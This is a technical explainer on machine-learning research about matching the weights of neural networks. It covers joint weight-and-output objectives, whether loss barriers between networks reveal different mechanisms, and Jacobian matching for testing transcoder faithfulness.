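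*Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (2020) uses a test problem with the same feature. The goal is to bring the weights close to two points that are a distance of 2 apart. The error for each point is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the weights to that point. Halfway between the points both errors are 0.63, while at either point they are 0 and 0.98. An equally weighted sum of the errors is therefore lower at either point than halfway between them. If the errors were squared distances, the sum would be lowest halfway.

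One remedy, called Tchebycheff scalarisation, minimises the larger of the two weighted errors instead of their sum. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the three copies score 5, 3.5 and 5, so the balanced copy is chosen. This method can reach the whole front, but which error is larger can change during the search, and Chen and colleagues note that the resulting kinks in the objective slow down gradient methods.

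The problem may be milder in practice than in these examples. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained a network to edit the weights of other networks, in one case to reduce bias in classifiers of census data. A weighted sum produced a Pareto front similar to the one from a method that can reach concave parts, although covering the front with the weighted sum required trying more settings.

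There is only weak evidence from trained networks of a trade-off between weight error and the loss of the averaged network. For the MLPs on Fashion-MNIST, Ito and colleagues measured a barrier of −0.18 after weight matching and −0.34 after straight-through matching (a negative barrier means the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals). The straight-through orderings left the weights further apart, so each method did better on its own criterion. For VGG11 and ResNet20, the differences in barrier were within the noise. An ordering that has not been tried could still beat both methods.

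### Matching the hidden activations as well

Outputs alone can't tell A from its sign-flipped copy, but hidden activations can. In the two-weight example, the hidden unit's activation is $x$ in A and $wx$ in B, so the unit-by-unit error is $(w-1)^2$. Adding it to the output error gives

$$J = \lambda\big[(a-1)^2 + (w-1)^2\big] + (1-\lambda)\big[(w-1)^2 + (aw-1)^2\big].$$

The starting point (−1, −1) still has the right outputs, but it now has a hidden error of 4. For any given $w$, one can solve for the best $a$, which leaves

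$$J = (w-1)^2\left[1 + \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)w^2}\right].$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, this falls steadily as $w$ rises from −1 to 1, so the false minimum is gone and B reaches the target.

The false minimum still exists when $\lambda$ is below about 0.043. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it lies near $a = -4.05$ and $w = -0.17$. The hidden error is smaller for a small negative $w$ than for a large one, and $a$ grows in magnitude to keep the output roughly right. The weight error there is about 27, more than three times its value at the start.

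Allowing a linear map between the hidden layers would undo the benefit. Multiplying B's hidden activation by $1/w$ removes the hidden error for any non-zero $w$, which brings back the original objective and its threshold of 0.2. Allowing the map makes it easier to recognise equivalent copies, but the hidden error can't help the search choose between them because it is zero for all of them.

Hidden activations can also free a search over reorderings. In the earlier example with two hidden layers of two units, weight matching got stuck at a weight error of 4, because swapping the units in either layer alone raised it to 6. On an input of 1, each mismatched layer has an activation error of 2, so the total activation error is also 4. Swapping one layer cuts it to 2. The joint objective therefore goes from 4 to

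$$6\lambda + 2(1-\lambda) = 2 + 4\lambda,$$

which is an improvement whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/2. Swapping the other layer then brings both errors to zero.

A search like this would take little more computation than the separate methods. One can add the score tables from weight matching and activation matching, weighted by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and solve a single assignment problem for each layer.

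### Reconstructing networks from compressed weights

The clearest experiment with a joint objective concerns a related task. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025) trained networks called autoencoders to compress the weights of small image classifiers by a factor of about 4.5 and then reconstruct them. Earlier autoencoders of this kind minimised the weight error and made it low, yet the reconstructed classifiers performed much worse than the originals.

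Meynent and colleagues added an output error, which they call a behavioural loss:

$$L = \gamma L_C + (1-\gamma)\big[\beta\, L_{\text{weight}} + (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{output}}\big].$$

They set $\beta$, which plays the role of $\lambda$, to 0.1. The term $L_C$, with $\gamma = 0.05$, is a contrastive loss that encourages reordered copies of the same classifier to have similar compressed forms. To compute the output error, they ran each classifier and its reconstruction on the same 256 training images. This needs no labels because it compares the two networks' outputs with each other.

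They explain the difference between the two errors by comparing gradients. Let $d$ be the difference between the reconstructed and original weights, and let $G$ hold the derivatives of the reconstructed weights with respect to the autoencoder's own weights. For a single classifier, the gradients are

$$d^\top G \quad\text{for the weight error}, \qquad d^\top F G \quad\text{for the output error (approximately)}.$$

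The matrix $F$ is nearly the same as the matrix $M$ that locally relates weight error to output error, so the weight differences that change the outputs most contribute most to the output error.

The approximation requires $d$ to be small, which the group justifies by noting that the objective includes the weight error. The argument therefore doesn't cover training on the output error alone. At (−1, −1) in the two-weight example, the same approximation around A predicts an output error of 16, but the true error is 0.

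The experiments used three collections of 1,200 convolutional networks, each with 10,853 weights. The networks in a collection shared an architecture and a dataset but differed in their seeds and training settings. One collection used EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The table gives the average distance between original and reconstructed weights, and the share of images on which the original and reconstructed networks gave the same answer. The tested networks were not used to train the autoencoder, and all three versions included the contrastive loss.

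| Error in the objective | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error only | 30.7; 50.0% | 31.3; 31.9% | 41.4; 35.9% |
| Output error only | 55.7; 26.6% | 60.7; 11.8% | 67.4; 18.5% |
| Both | 27.1; 87.0% | 30.0; 59.6% | 43.6; 65.8% |

Training on the output error alone gave the worst agreement in outputs, close to chance for CIFAR-10. A trade-off with another objective can't explain this, since the only other term in the loss was a small contrastive one. Either the training got stuck, or what the autoencoder learned didn't generalise to new networks. Meynent and colleagues suggest that the weight error acts as a regulariser, keeping the reconstruction near the original while the output error adjusts it.

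Adding the output error to the weight error greatly improved agreement and barely changed the distance. The distance fell slightly for two of the three collections, so most of the gain came without any increase in weight error.

A small trade-off may remain. When the group raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance for EuroSAT fell from 40.6 to 35.9 on the validation networks, but agreement also fell, from 66.6% to 61.4%. Compression could cause a real trade-off, because when an autoencoder can't reproduce every weight, training determines which differences remain.

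Minimising both errors also made the reconstructions much better at classifying images. The best network in the CIFAR-10 collection was 70.1% accurate. The best reconstruction reached 51.2% with the weight error alone and 69.5% with both errors. For SVHN the three figures were 91.0%, 74.5% and 90.4%, and for EuroSAT they were 88.5%, 68.6% and 87.7%. But reconstructions of weak networks tended to be more accurate than the originals, which means they failed to copy them.

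The results depended heavily on the inputs used to compute the output error. With random noise, the reconstructed networks did little better than guessing. Photographs from STL-10, whose categories are similar to those of CIFAR-10, worked fairly well for the CIFAR-10 networks but failed for the house-number networks.

An autoencoder's target is one particular network, so a perfect match exists by construction. The results show that in this case, reducing one error can help reduce the other. Two independently trained networks may have no perfect match, so reducing one error could increase the other.

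### Evidence from independently trained networks

There is little direct evidence on minimising both weight error and activation error between two independently trained networks. Methods that match units usually compare either activations or weights. Recent work still does this, including *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (Morelli and Eckstein, 2026), which merges only the most similar units of two networks and keeps the rest separate.

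The closest experiment comes from the ordering-predicting network of Navon and colleagues. Besides shuffled copies with known answers, they trained it on other pairs of networks, with an objective that added the weight error after matching to the loss at a random point on the straight line between the matched networks. This is a joint objective, although its second part measures the performance of a mixture and not the difference between the two networks' outputs. The group removed each part in turn and measured the barriers:

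| Added to the known shuffles | MLPs, MNIST | MLPs, CIFAR-10 | Networks that each store one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error | 0.061 | 0.343 | 0.127 |
| Loss on the line | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.078 | 0.087 |

Once the objective included the loss on the line, adding the weight error made little difference for the classifiers. For the networks that store images, it raised the barrier by 38%, and Navon's group advises leaving it out in such cases. For the autoencoders, by contrast, the weight error was essential. A likely reason for the difference is that a search over orderings already keeps B's function fixed, so a term that holds the weights in place is less necessary.

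The two errors can also enter through a single measure of distance. For one layer that receives the same input $z$ in both networks, with $C = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$,

$$\lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W z\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Delta W\,[\lambda I + (1-\lambda)C]\,\Delta W^\top\big).$$

Plain weight matching corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, and the data-weighted version from Ferbach and colleagues to $\lambda = 0$. The data-weighted version compares the layers on a shared input, while activation matching compares what each network computes from its own earlier layers. Values of $\lambda$ in between would still penalise weight differences in directions that the data rarely use.

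### Changing λ during the search

$\lambda$ can vary during training. In the two-weight example, B can escape its stopping point if $\lambda$ rises slowly from 0.1. The stopping point moves from −0.873 to −0.5 as $\lambda$ approaches 0.2, then disappears, and B continues to the target. Lowering $\lambda$ afterwards doesn't bring B back, because the target is a minimum for every $\lambda$. Starting with a high $\lambda$ and then lowering it also works, as long as B's weights have become positive before $\lambda$ drops.

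But we can't conclude anything about B from reaching A this way, because with $\lambda$ above 0.2, a network that starts at (3, −2) and computes $-6x$ also ends up at A. When the search can change the weights freely, the useful evidence is how high the output error rises along the way. In the example, the output error must reach 1 between the two branches, whereas the loss stayed low along the paths that Tian's group built.

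Searches over equivalent copies don't have this problem, and researchers already use a crude schedule for them. They match the weights first and then adjust the ordering to reduce the loss of the averaged network, which is like switching $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. Navon's group tested this with a gradient-based search over permutations. Starting from the weight-matching solution lowered the final barrier from 0.36 to 0.31 for VGG11, and from 0.31 to 0.24 for a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Weight matching was a useful starting point for VGG11 even though, on its own, it had left a higher barrier than no matching at all. For the smaller network, starting from activation matching lowered the barrier further, to 0.10.

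Some methods adjust the weights on the errors automatically. Chen and colleagues describe one called dynamic weight average, which compares each error's last two values and gives more weight to errors that are falling slowly. If B stopped at the false minimum, neither error would be changing, so the method would weight them equally. This sets $\lambda = 1/2$, well above the threshold of 0.2, so B would start moving again.

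The same setting would not help in the example with two hidden layers. There the search can escape only with a lower $\lambda$, because the first swap stops reducing $J$ once $\lambda$ reaches 1/2.

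## Whether a loss barrier shows a different mechanism

After a search for a match, researchers usually check whether a loss barrier remains on the straight line between the two networks. It is natural to go on and draw a conclusion about how the networks work. If a barrier remains, the argument runs as follows:

1. No alignment removes the barrier between the two networks.
2. If the networks had the same mechanism, some alignment would remove it.
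3. Therefore, their mechanisms differ.

If the barrier has gone, the argument runs the other way:

1. After alignment, there is no barrier between the two networks.
2. Networks with no barrier between them have the same mechanism.
3. Therefore, their mechanisms are the same.

Both arguments are logically valid, so whether they are sound depends on their premises, and it is possible to accept one without the other. For example, networks that share a mechanism might always have a low-loss line between them, while networks with different mechanisms sometimes have one too. In that case, a barrier would prove that two networks use different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier wouldn't show whether their mechanisms match.

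### Defining a mechanism by what a network ignores

The claim that a barrier reveals a different mechanism comes mainly from Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They treat each image as the product of several independent attributes, such as the shape of the object and the background behind it. An *intervention* gives one attribute a new value and leaves the others alone. A network $f$ is *invariant* to attribute $i$ if changing it doesn't raise the average loss:

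$$\mathcal{L}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(f, D_{i \to \alpha}),$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $D_{i \to \alpha}$ is the same dataset with attribute $i$ set to $\alpha$ in every example. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same attributes on a stated list. A network that recognises planes by their shape and one that recognises them by the blue sky are dissimilar, because only the first keeps working when someone swaps the backgrounds.

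This definition considers only behaviour on altered inputs, not the internal computation. For example, the correct sorting and duplicate-finding procedures described in the first section count as mechanistically similar because no intervention can separate them. The definition also ignores how much a network relies on each attribute. A network that relies mostly on shape and a little on background counts as similar to one that does the reverse, because both are sensitive to both attributes.

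The narrower definition makes the conclusion easier to check. Under it, "their mechanisms differ" means that some change to the inputs harms one network and not the other, and researchers can test that without measuring a barrier.

### Photographs with a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues created networks with a known difference by adding a box of 3 × 3 pixels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, in a position that depended on the category. Networks tend to learn the easiest useful feature, so when the box's position reliably indicates the category, a network learns to rely on the box and makes little use of the rest of the picture. A network trained without boxes doesn't learn to use them. In a CIFAR-100 version, the colour and position of the box together indicated the category. A third dataset joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a clothing picture from Fashion-MNIST that predicted the photograph's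 category.

For the CIFAR-10 version, the group tested ResNet-18s on images with the usual box, with no box, with a box in a random position, and with the usual box on a picture from some other category. Barriers remained on the straight lines between box-reading and picture-reading networks, even after activation matching. But the group easily found simple low-loss curves. If the two networks have weights $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$, and $\Theta_C$ is a third set of weights, each curve consists of the points

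$$(1-t)\big[(1-t)\,\Theta_A + t\,\Theta_C\big] + t\,\big[(1-t)\,\Theta_C + t\,\Theta_B\big]$$

for $t$ between 0 and 1. The curve starts at $\Theta_A$, bends towards $\Theta_C$ and ends at $\Theta_B$, and training chooses $\Theta_C$ to keep the loss low along the way. The loss stayed low only on the kind of images used to fit the curve. On the altered images, accuracy changed along the way, as it must if the network gradually stops reading the box.

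Based on these and similar results, the group conjectured that two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if no architectural symmetry removes the loss barrier between them. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer on a simplified kind of data.

The barriers between separately trained networks are weak evidence that the networks use different mechanisms. Jordan's group had found that averaging the weights of matched ResNet18s trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images produces a network that performs badly, unless one also rescales the activations. So a barrier after matching is normal for this architecture, whether or not one of the networks relies on boxes.

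Fine-tuning gives better evidence, because the two networks share most of their history. The group took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between a network's weights before and after fine-tuning, and the network kept following the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped following the box. When the box had predicted the category perfectly during the original training, the networks had learned nothing about the pictures that they could reuse, and a barrier appeared at every learning rate.

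The group then created barriers on purpose. Their method fine-tunes a network on 2,500 images without boxes and adds two terms to the loss. The barrier term raises the loss, up to a limit of 1, at random points on the line between the fine-tuned and original weights. The invariance term makes each category's average activations in the second-to-last layer similar with and without the box. The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks originally trained with boxes on 70% of their images. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it follows the box, so chance is about 10% and lower is better.

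| Fine-tuning | No box | Usual box | Random box | Usual box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 76% | 99% | 28% | 79% |
| With the invariance term only | 76% | 90% | 72% | 19% |
| With the barrier term only | 73% | 65% | 71% | 8% |
| With both terms | 73% | 69% | 72% | 9% |

The barrier term alone was enough to stop the network from following the box, even though the term doesn't specify what the network should ignore. This fits the conjecture well. But the term can't guarantee a new mechanism, because it measures loss along the line between the raw weights. A copy of the original network with its units shuffled would also have a high barrier on that line, despite having the same mechanism. Gradient descent could therefore have met the objective without finding a network that ignores the box.

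### Sentence classifiers that generalise differently

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern among networks that nobody had designed to differ. They studied 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classification layer varied.

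"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A network that only counts shared words would accept both conclusions. HANS, a diagnostic test set, contains sentence pairs that detect this shortcut.

Juneja and colleagues grouped the networks by measuring the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between two networks. For example, the loss might be much lower halfway along the line than at either end, with a bump nearby that never rises above the endpoints. Measuring only the ordinary barrier would miss that bump.

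The networks fell into two groups, with low gaps within each group and higher gaps between them. On ordinary test sentences, the 88 networks in the larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy and the 12 in the smaller group 83.9%. On the HANS sentence pairs that share words but don't follow from each other, the averages were 30.1% for the larger group and 9.6% for the smaller. The smaller group behaved as though word order hardly mattered, while the larger group seemed to use shortcuts based on sentence structure.

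Mismatched units probably don't explain these barriers. The networks inherited the same arrangement of units from BERT, and when the researchers ran the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, the best ordering was the existing one. The common starting point also makes it less likely that different rotations of the residual stream caused the barriers between groups.

But the two groups' strategies differ only in degree. Even the larger group gave the wrong answer on about 70% of the difficult pairs, and its members varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the two groups scored 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on the diagnostic test, and scores on the ordinary test set predicted a network's group better than diagnostic scores did. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one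 of the 48 networks stood apart.

Two results in the same paper count against inferring a network's strategy from a barrier. In the same sentence experiment, RoBERTa networks, which have BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had barriers about as large as BERT's but formed no clear groups and did much better on HANS. So barriers of this size can occur without a split into two strategies. Among the BERT networks, plain distance between the weights also separated the groups and predicted their HANS results very well, so the barriers may add little information beyond the distances.

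### Barriers between networks that behave alike

The premise that no alignment removes the barrier is hard to establish. A match can fail for four reasons, and a failure is weak evidence of a different mechanism if the search stopped early or covered too few symmetries. Lubana's group allowed for reordering and thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter much for networks trained by gradient descent. That may be reasonable for their convolutional networks, but it is wrong for transformers. In the experiments by Theus and colleagues, the barriers between vision transformers disappeared only when the search could also rotate the residual stream. Someone who tried only reordering would have concluded that the mechanisms differed, based on the false premise that no alignment removes the barriers.

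The two classifiers that Ainsworth's group built by hand are a counterexample to the other premise, that networks sharing a mechanism can always be aligned without a barrier. The two give identical outputs everywhere in the square, so any intervention that keeps the inputs inside the square affects them equally. They are therefore mechanistically similar by the invariance definition, yet no reordering removes the barrier between them.

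Lubana's group could reply that their conjecture allows every architectural symmetry, not just reordering. How much the conjecture claims then depends on which changes count as symmetries. If every change that preserves the function counts, the conjecture is trivially true of these two classifiers, because one such change turns the first into the second. Tran's group acknowledged that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of deep transformers.

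If "mechanism" instead means the internal computation, rather than being defined by invariance, the hand-built classifiers have different mechanisms, since one tests $x_2$ in its first layer and the other tests $x_1$. The barrier then reflects a real difference, but only in the order of two steps. It doesn't show whether the networks would fail on different inputs.

A weaker claim still holds. If two networks share most of their training, so that their units and coordinates still correspond, but a loss barrier has formed between them, it's worth checking whether they respond differently to unusual inputs. They often will, and the RoBERTa result is a reason to check.

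### No barrier between networks that work differently

The argument that two networks share a mechanism because no barrier separates them is weaker, and Lubana's group never made it. They point out that their results don't rule out straight low-loss lines between mechanistically dissimilar networks, and that linear models always have them.

Suppose that a model multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results, and that in all the training data the two features are equal and the target equals both of them. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the first feature, and a model with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. Both fit perfectly, and there is no loss barrier between them because every model on the line between them also fits perfectly. For example, with weights (0.5, 0.5) and features (2, 2), the output is still 2. But if the features are (2, 6), the two models output 2 and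 6, and the midpoint outputs 4. If the first feature is the shape of an object and the second is its background, these are the two mechanisms that one would want to tell apart.

Lubana's group argues from a simplified case that, for networks with hidden layers, a straight low-loss line can join two networks only if their mechanisms are similarly complex. A box in a corner is much simpler to detect than the shape of a frog, which may be why their networks showed such clear barriers. Networks that rely on different shortcuts of about the same difficulty might have no barrier between them. Fine-tuning could then swap one shortcut for another without crossing a barrier.

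Averaging two networks' weights can also work because the networks hardly interact. The very wide networks that Ito's group averaged without matching had mostly separate sets of active units. The same group later merged a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing, which does not show that the two classifiers use the same mechanism.

Networks can differ even within one of the groups that Juneja's team found. Along the straight line between the weights of two networks that relied on shared words, the loss on HANS fell substantially towards the middle, although accuracy didn't improve consistently. The network at the midpoint therefore didn't behave exactly as those two did.

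Lubana's group proposes a stricter test called *mechanistic connectivity*, which requires the loss to stay low along the path on every altered version of the dataset as well as on the original. The two linear models fail this test because the loss on data with an altered second feature rises along the line between them. But comparing the two models directly on the same altered data shows the difference just as well, with less work.

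### Can a mechanism change gradually without raising the loss?

A more ambitious version of the argument also applies to curved paths. In this version, if every step along a path is tiny and the loss never rises, the network can't change its mechanism along the way, so every network on the path must work in the same way.

*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, a forum report on a week-and-a-half research project, started from this idea. A "Rashomon ridge" is a connected set of equally good networks, and a "skeleton" is the part of a network that it can't do without. The team reasoned that all the networks on a ridge should share a skeleton, and that stripping away everything else should expose it.

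They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers and continued training them with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and drives many of them to zero. They then deleted all the weights below a threshold, which barely reduced accuracy even at the highest threshold, 0.05. If the two classifiers had become the same network, they would make the same predictions even on images unlike their training data. So the team ran both on handwritten digits and measured the cosine similarity of their predictions.

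The two families of networks showed no sign of converging as they were pruned. Most pairs in a collection of 56 variants had a similarity above 0.6. The team concluded that either the ridge is harder to move along than they had assumed, or the networks on it work by different mechanisms.

The experiment doesn't show which of these is right, because the team never checked that a low-loss path joined their two classifiers. Predictions on digits are also an indirect measure of internal structure. The linear example gives a simpler reason to expect failure. The absolute weights add up to 1 everywhere on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the L1 penalty doesn't push either model towards the other. Deleting the zero weights then leaves two different skeletons, even though the loss is the same everywhere on the line between the models.

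The team had considered networks with two skeletons but mostly dismissed them because they thought a fully trained network wouldn't have a spare one. A commenter replied that unused units could gradually form an entirely different model, which could then be switched on while the original is switched off. The three-unit path in an earlier section gets from $|x_1 + x_2|$ to $|x_1 - x_2|$ this way, through many small steps that don't raise the training loss.

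Gradient descent can also build a second algorithm while the network still relies on the first. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, another forum post, argues this from *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts getting new examples right. When Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had learned modular addition, they found that the circuits for the general method had started to form almost at the beginning of training. For much of that time, memorisation determined nearly all of the outputs. This differs from the common picture, in which the network sits in a memorisation basin until it stumbles on a path to the general solution. A single setting of the weights can therefore contain parts of two algorithms, and the visible shape of the loss mostly reflects the dominant one.

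One commenter objected that papers by Lubana's and Juneja's groups had found that networks share a basin if and only if they generalise alike. Another pointed out that this evidence concerns only straight lines. Both are partly right, since Lubana's group had used simple curves to connect networks that read the box with networks that read the picture.

Lubana's group had stated that, given enough spare units, a low-loss path connects any two solutions, however different their mechanisms. In the discussion, a commenter noticed that one of the theorems behind this claim assumes the solution is unique apart from reordering, which rules out different mechanisms. The commenter later accepted that a second theorem, by Nguyen in 2019, does support the claim, but only if some layer has two hidden units for every training example, which is 100,000 units for CIFAR-10. The curves the group found between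 ordinary ResNets are more relevant to real networks than the theorem is.

A further reply defended the link between basins and algorithms by defining a basin much more strictly. Two points share a basin, under this definition, only if internal symmetries turn one into the other, so they must have the same intermediate representations as well as the same outputs. Every new piece of circuitry then moves the network into a new basin, and a network that is grokking passes through dozens of them. This preserves the link, but only by making it true by definition. Measuring the loss between two networks also can't determine whether they share a basin in this sense.

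In modular addition, too, a curved low-loss path between two networks doesn't show whether they learned the same mechanism. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used a path-finding method from Tian's group to join independently trained networks that add numbers modulo 97. Along the path, loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, with similar results in ten repetitions. Researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on this kind of task learn the same circuits or completely different ones, and a low-loss path is compatible with either view.

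### Networks forked from one checkpoint

In the most recent study, *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) compared how the loss and the outputs change along the same line. They trained small MLPs and convolutional networks on MNIST. At various points in training, they copied a network, including its optimiser state, and continued training the two copies with different batch orders until epoch 500. They compared these "siblings" with networks trained separately from the start.

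Along the straight line between two networks A and B, they tracked the loss and also the average distance from the outputs of both ends,

$$E(\alpha) = \tfrac12\big(\lVert F_\alpha - F_A \rVert + \lVert F_\alpha - F_B \rVert\big),$$

where $F_\alpha$ stands for the outputs, over a whole set of images, of the network a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from A to B. Most siblings had a low loss all along the line, while the separately trained pairs had much larger barriers. Siblings that forked later also had more similar outputs. But on test images, the loss and the error rate could stay almost level while the outputs changed appreciably.

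The arithmetic of squared error explains how this can happen. If a network's outputs $F$ differ from the targets by $e$ and then change by $\Delta F$, the loss changes by

$$2\,\langle e, \Delta F\rangle + \lVert \Delta F \rVert^2 ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average product of the two quantities. For a network that fits perfectly, $e$ is zero and only the squared term remains, so a typical output change of 0.03 raises the loss by just 0.0009. On a plot scaled to show large barriers, that looks flat. If the fit isn't perfect, the outputs can change without altering the loss at all. An error of 0.1 on one image can shrink while an error on another image grows to 0.1, with the sum of their squares constant throughout.

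The threshold for low loss also matters. Lanzillotta and Hofmann set theirs at a rise of ten times the average loss of the two ends. This is sensible for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, since ten times a tiny loss is still small, but it allows the outputs to change a lot.

Juneja's group had seen a more consequential case of the same thing. They joined a BERT classifier that relied on shared words to one that generalised better, along a curve where the ordinary loss was nearly constant. The loss on the difficult HANS sentences peaked partway, which someone monitoring only the ordinary loss would have missed.

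The siblings seem to share more than a low loss. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for weight changes within a single layer that have no first-order effect on a network's outputs for the training images. Convolutional siblings that forked at epoch 50 shared 60% of these directions on average, and those that forked at epoch 250 shared 75%. Along the line between siblings, a large proportion of the ReLU units also stayed on or off for the same images, far more than between separately trained networks. This is closer to evidence about mechanism because it concerns which units help compute each answer. They call the study preliminary, and it covers only small networks on an easy task.

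A common history can explain both the structure two networks share and the absence of a loss barrier between them. Yao and colleagues note that straight low-loss lines usually require either a shared early stretch of training or an alignment of the units. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the later two copies split, the lower the average loss on the line between them. Such copies inherit the same units in the same positions, and probably much of the same computation. Networks trained separately lack this correspondence until their units are aligned, and a low loss after alignment is weaker evidence that they also share the computation.

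## Tests of whether two networks share a mechanism

Loss barriers provide little information about how networks work inside, so researchers have developed tests that compare the computations more directly. The simplest candidate, activation error, measures only how closely two layers' activations match on the chosen inputs. Layers with a low activation error may still compute those activations in different ways and disagree on other inputs.

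This is a practical problem for researchers who use *transcoders*. A transcoder is a simplified replacement for one MLP layer of a language model. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, with only a few of its many units active at a time. Researchers study the transcoder instead of the layer because it's easier to interpret, which makes sense only if the two work the same way. Comparing a layer with its transcoder therefore raises the same question as comparing two independently trained networks.

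### A replacement that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case in which the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the original. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input entry with two ReLU units:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each entry of a training input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs, with a penalty on active units, learned almost exactly the same units as the layer.

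Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The layer does nothing special with $p$, but the transcoder now learned a unit that detects it and outputs it:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The transcoder's units for the first three entries also changed, so that they stayed off at $p$. The penalty explains this change, because the original method needs three active units at $p$ and the memorised answer needs only one. In Olah's tests, memorisation depended on how often $p$ appeared multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

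A hand-made version with three non-negative entries shows how this can go unnoticed. The memorising unit is $m = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and the replacement's first output is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3) + m$, with the other two outputs built the same way.

| Input | Layer's output | Replacement's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
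| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If one input in a thousand were (1, 1, 0) and the replacement were exact on the rest, the average squared error would be only 0.002.

Olah points out that a transcoder's mechanism can't differ much from the original network's, because it replaces one layer at a time and must reproduce each layer's output. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, since their units can write to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, using a toy logic network with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same behaviour.

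### Jacobian matching

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. (The earlier matrix $J$ held derivatives with respect to the weights.) If unit $i$ of a ReLU layer has incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weights $u_i$, then

$$J(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active at } x} u_i w_i^\top .$$

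Reordering the units only changes the order of the terms. Rescaling a unit multiplies $w_i$ by a number and divides $u_i$ by the same number, so their product stays the same. The Jacobian therefore describes the weights in a way that doesn't require matching hidden units.

At the memorised point (1, 1, 1), the layer and its hand-made replacement have the same output but very different Jacobians:

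$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{replacement}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output of the layer depends only on the corresponding input, whereas each output of the replacement depends on all three inputs. The activation error is 0, but the squared differences between the Jacobians add up to 6.

*Jacobian matching* adds this squared difference to the training loss. Computing the full tables would be very expensive for a large layer, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

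$$\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{replacement}}v \rVert^2 = \lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{replacement}} \rVert^2 .$$

In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorising unit, but the repair was incomplete because the units for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

The transcoder can also satisfy the new term without fixing its mechanism. A unit with large weights and a very negative bias might have an activation of 0.001 and a slope of 100. It then changes the Jacobian a lot but adds almost nothing to a penalty on activation size. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active units helped significantly.

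A perfect match may not be desirable. Many researchers think that language models store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for whatever else the neurons represent. A good explanation of the feature should leave out the nine small values. Olah calls all of this preliminary and asks readers to treat it with low confidence.

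Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the same comparison on real transcoders for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. The cosine similarity between a layer's Jacobian and its transcoder's was only about 0.3. Almost all of that similarity came from transcoder units whose incoming and outgoing weights closely matched those of a single neuron in the layer. The similarity was still about 0.3 using these units alone, and about 0.05 using only the rest.

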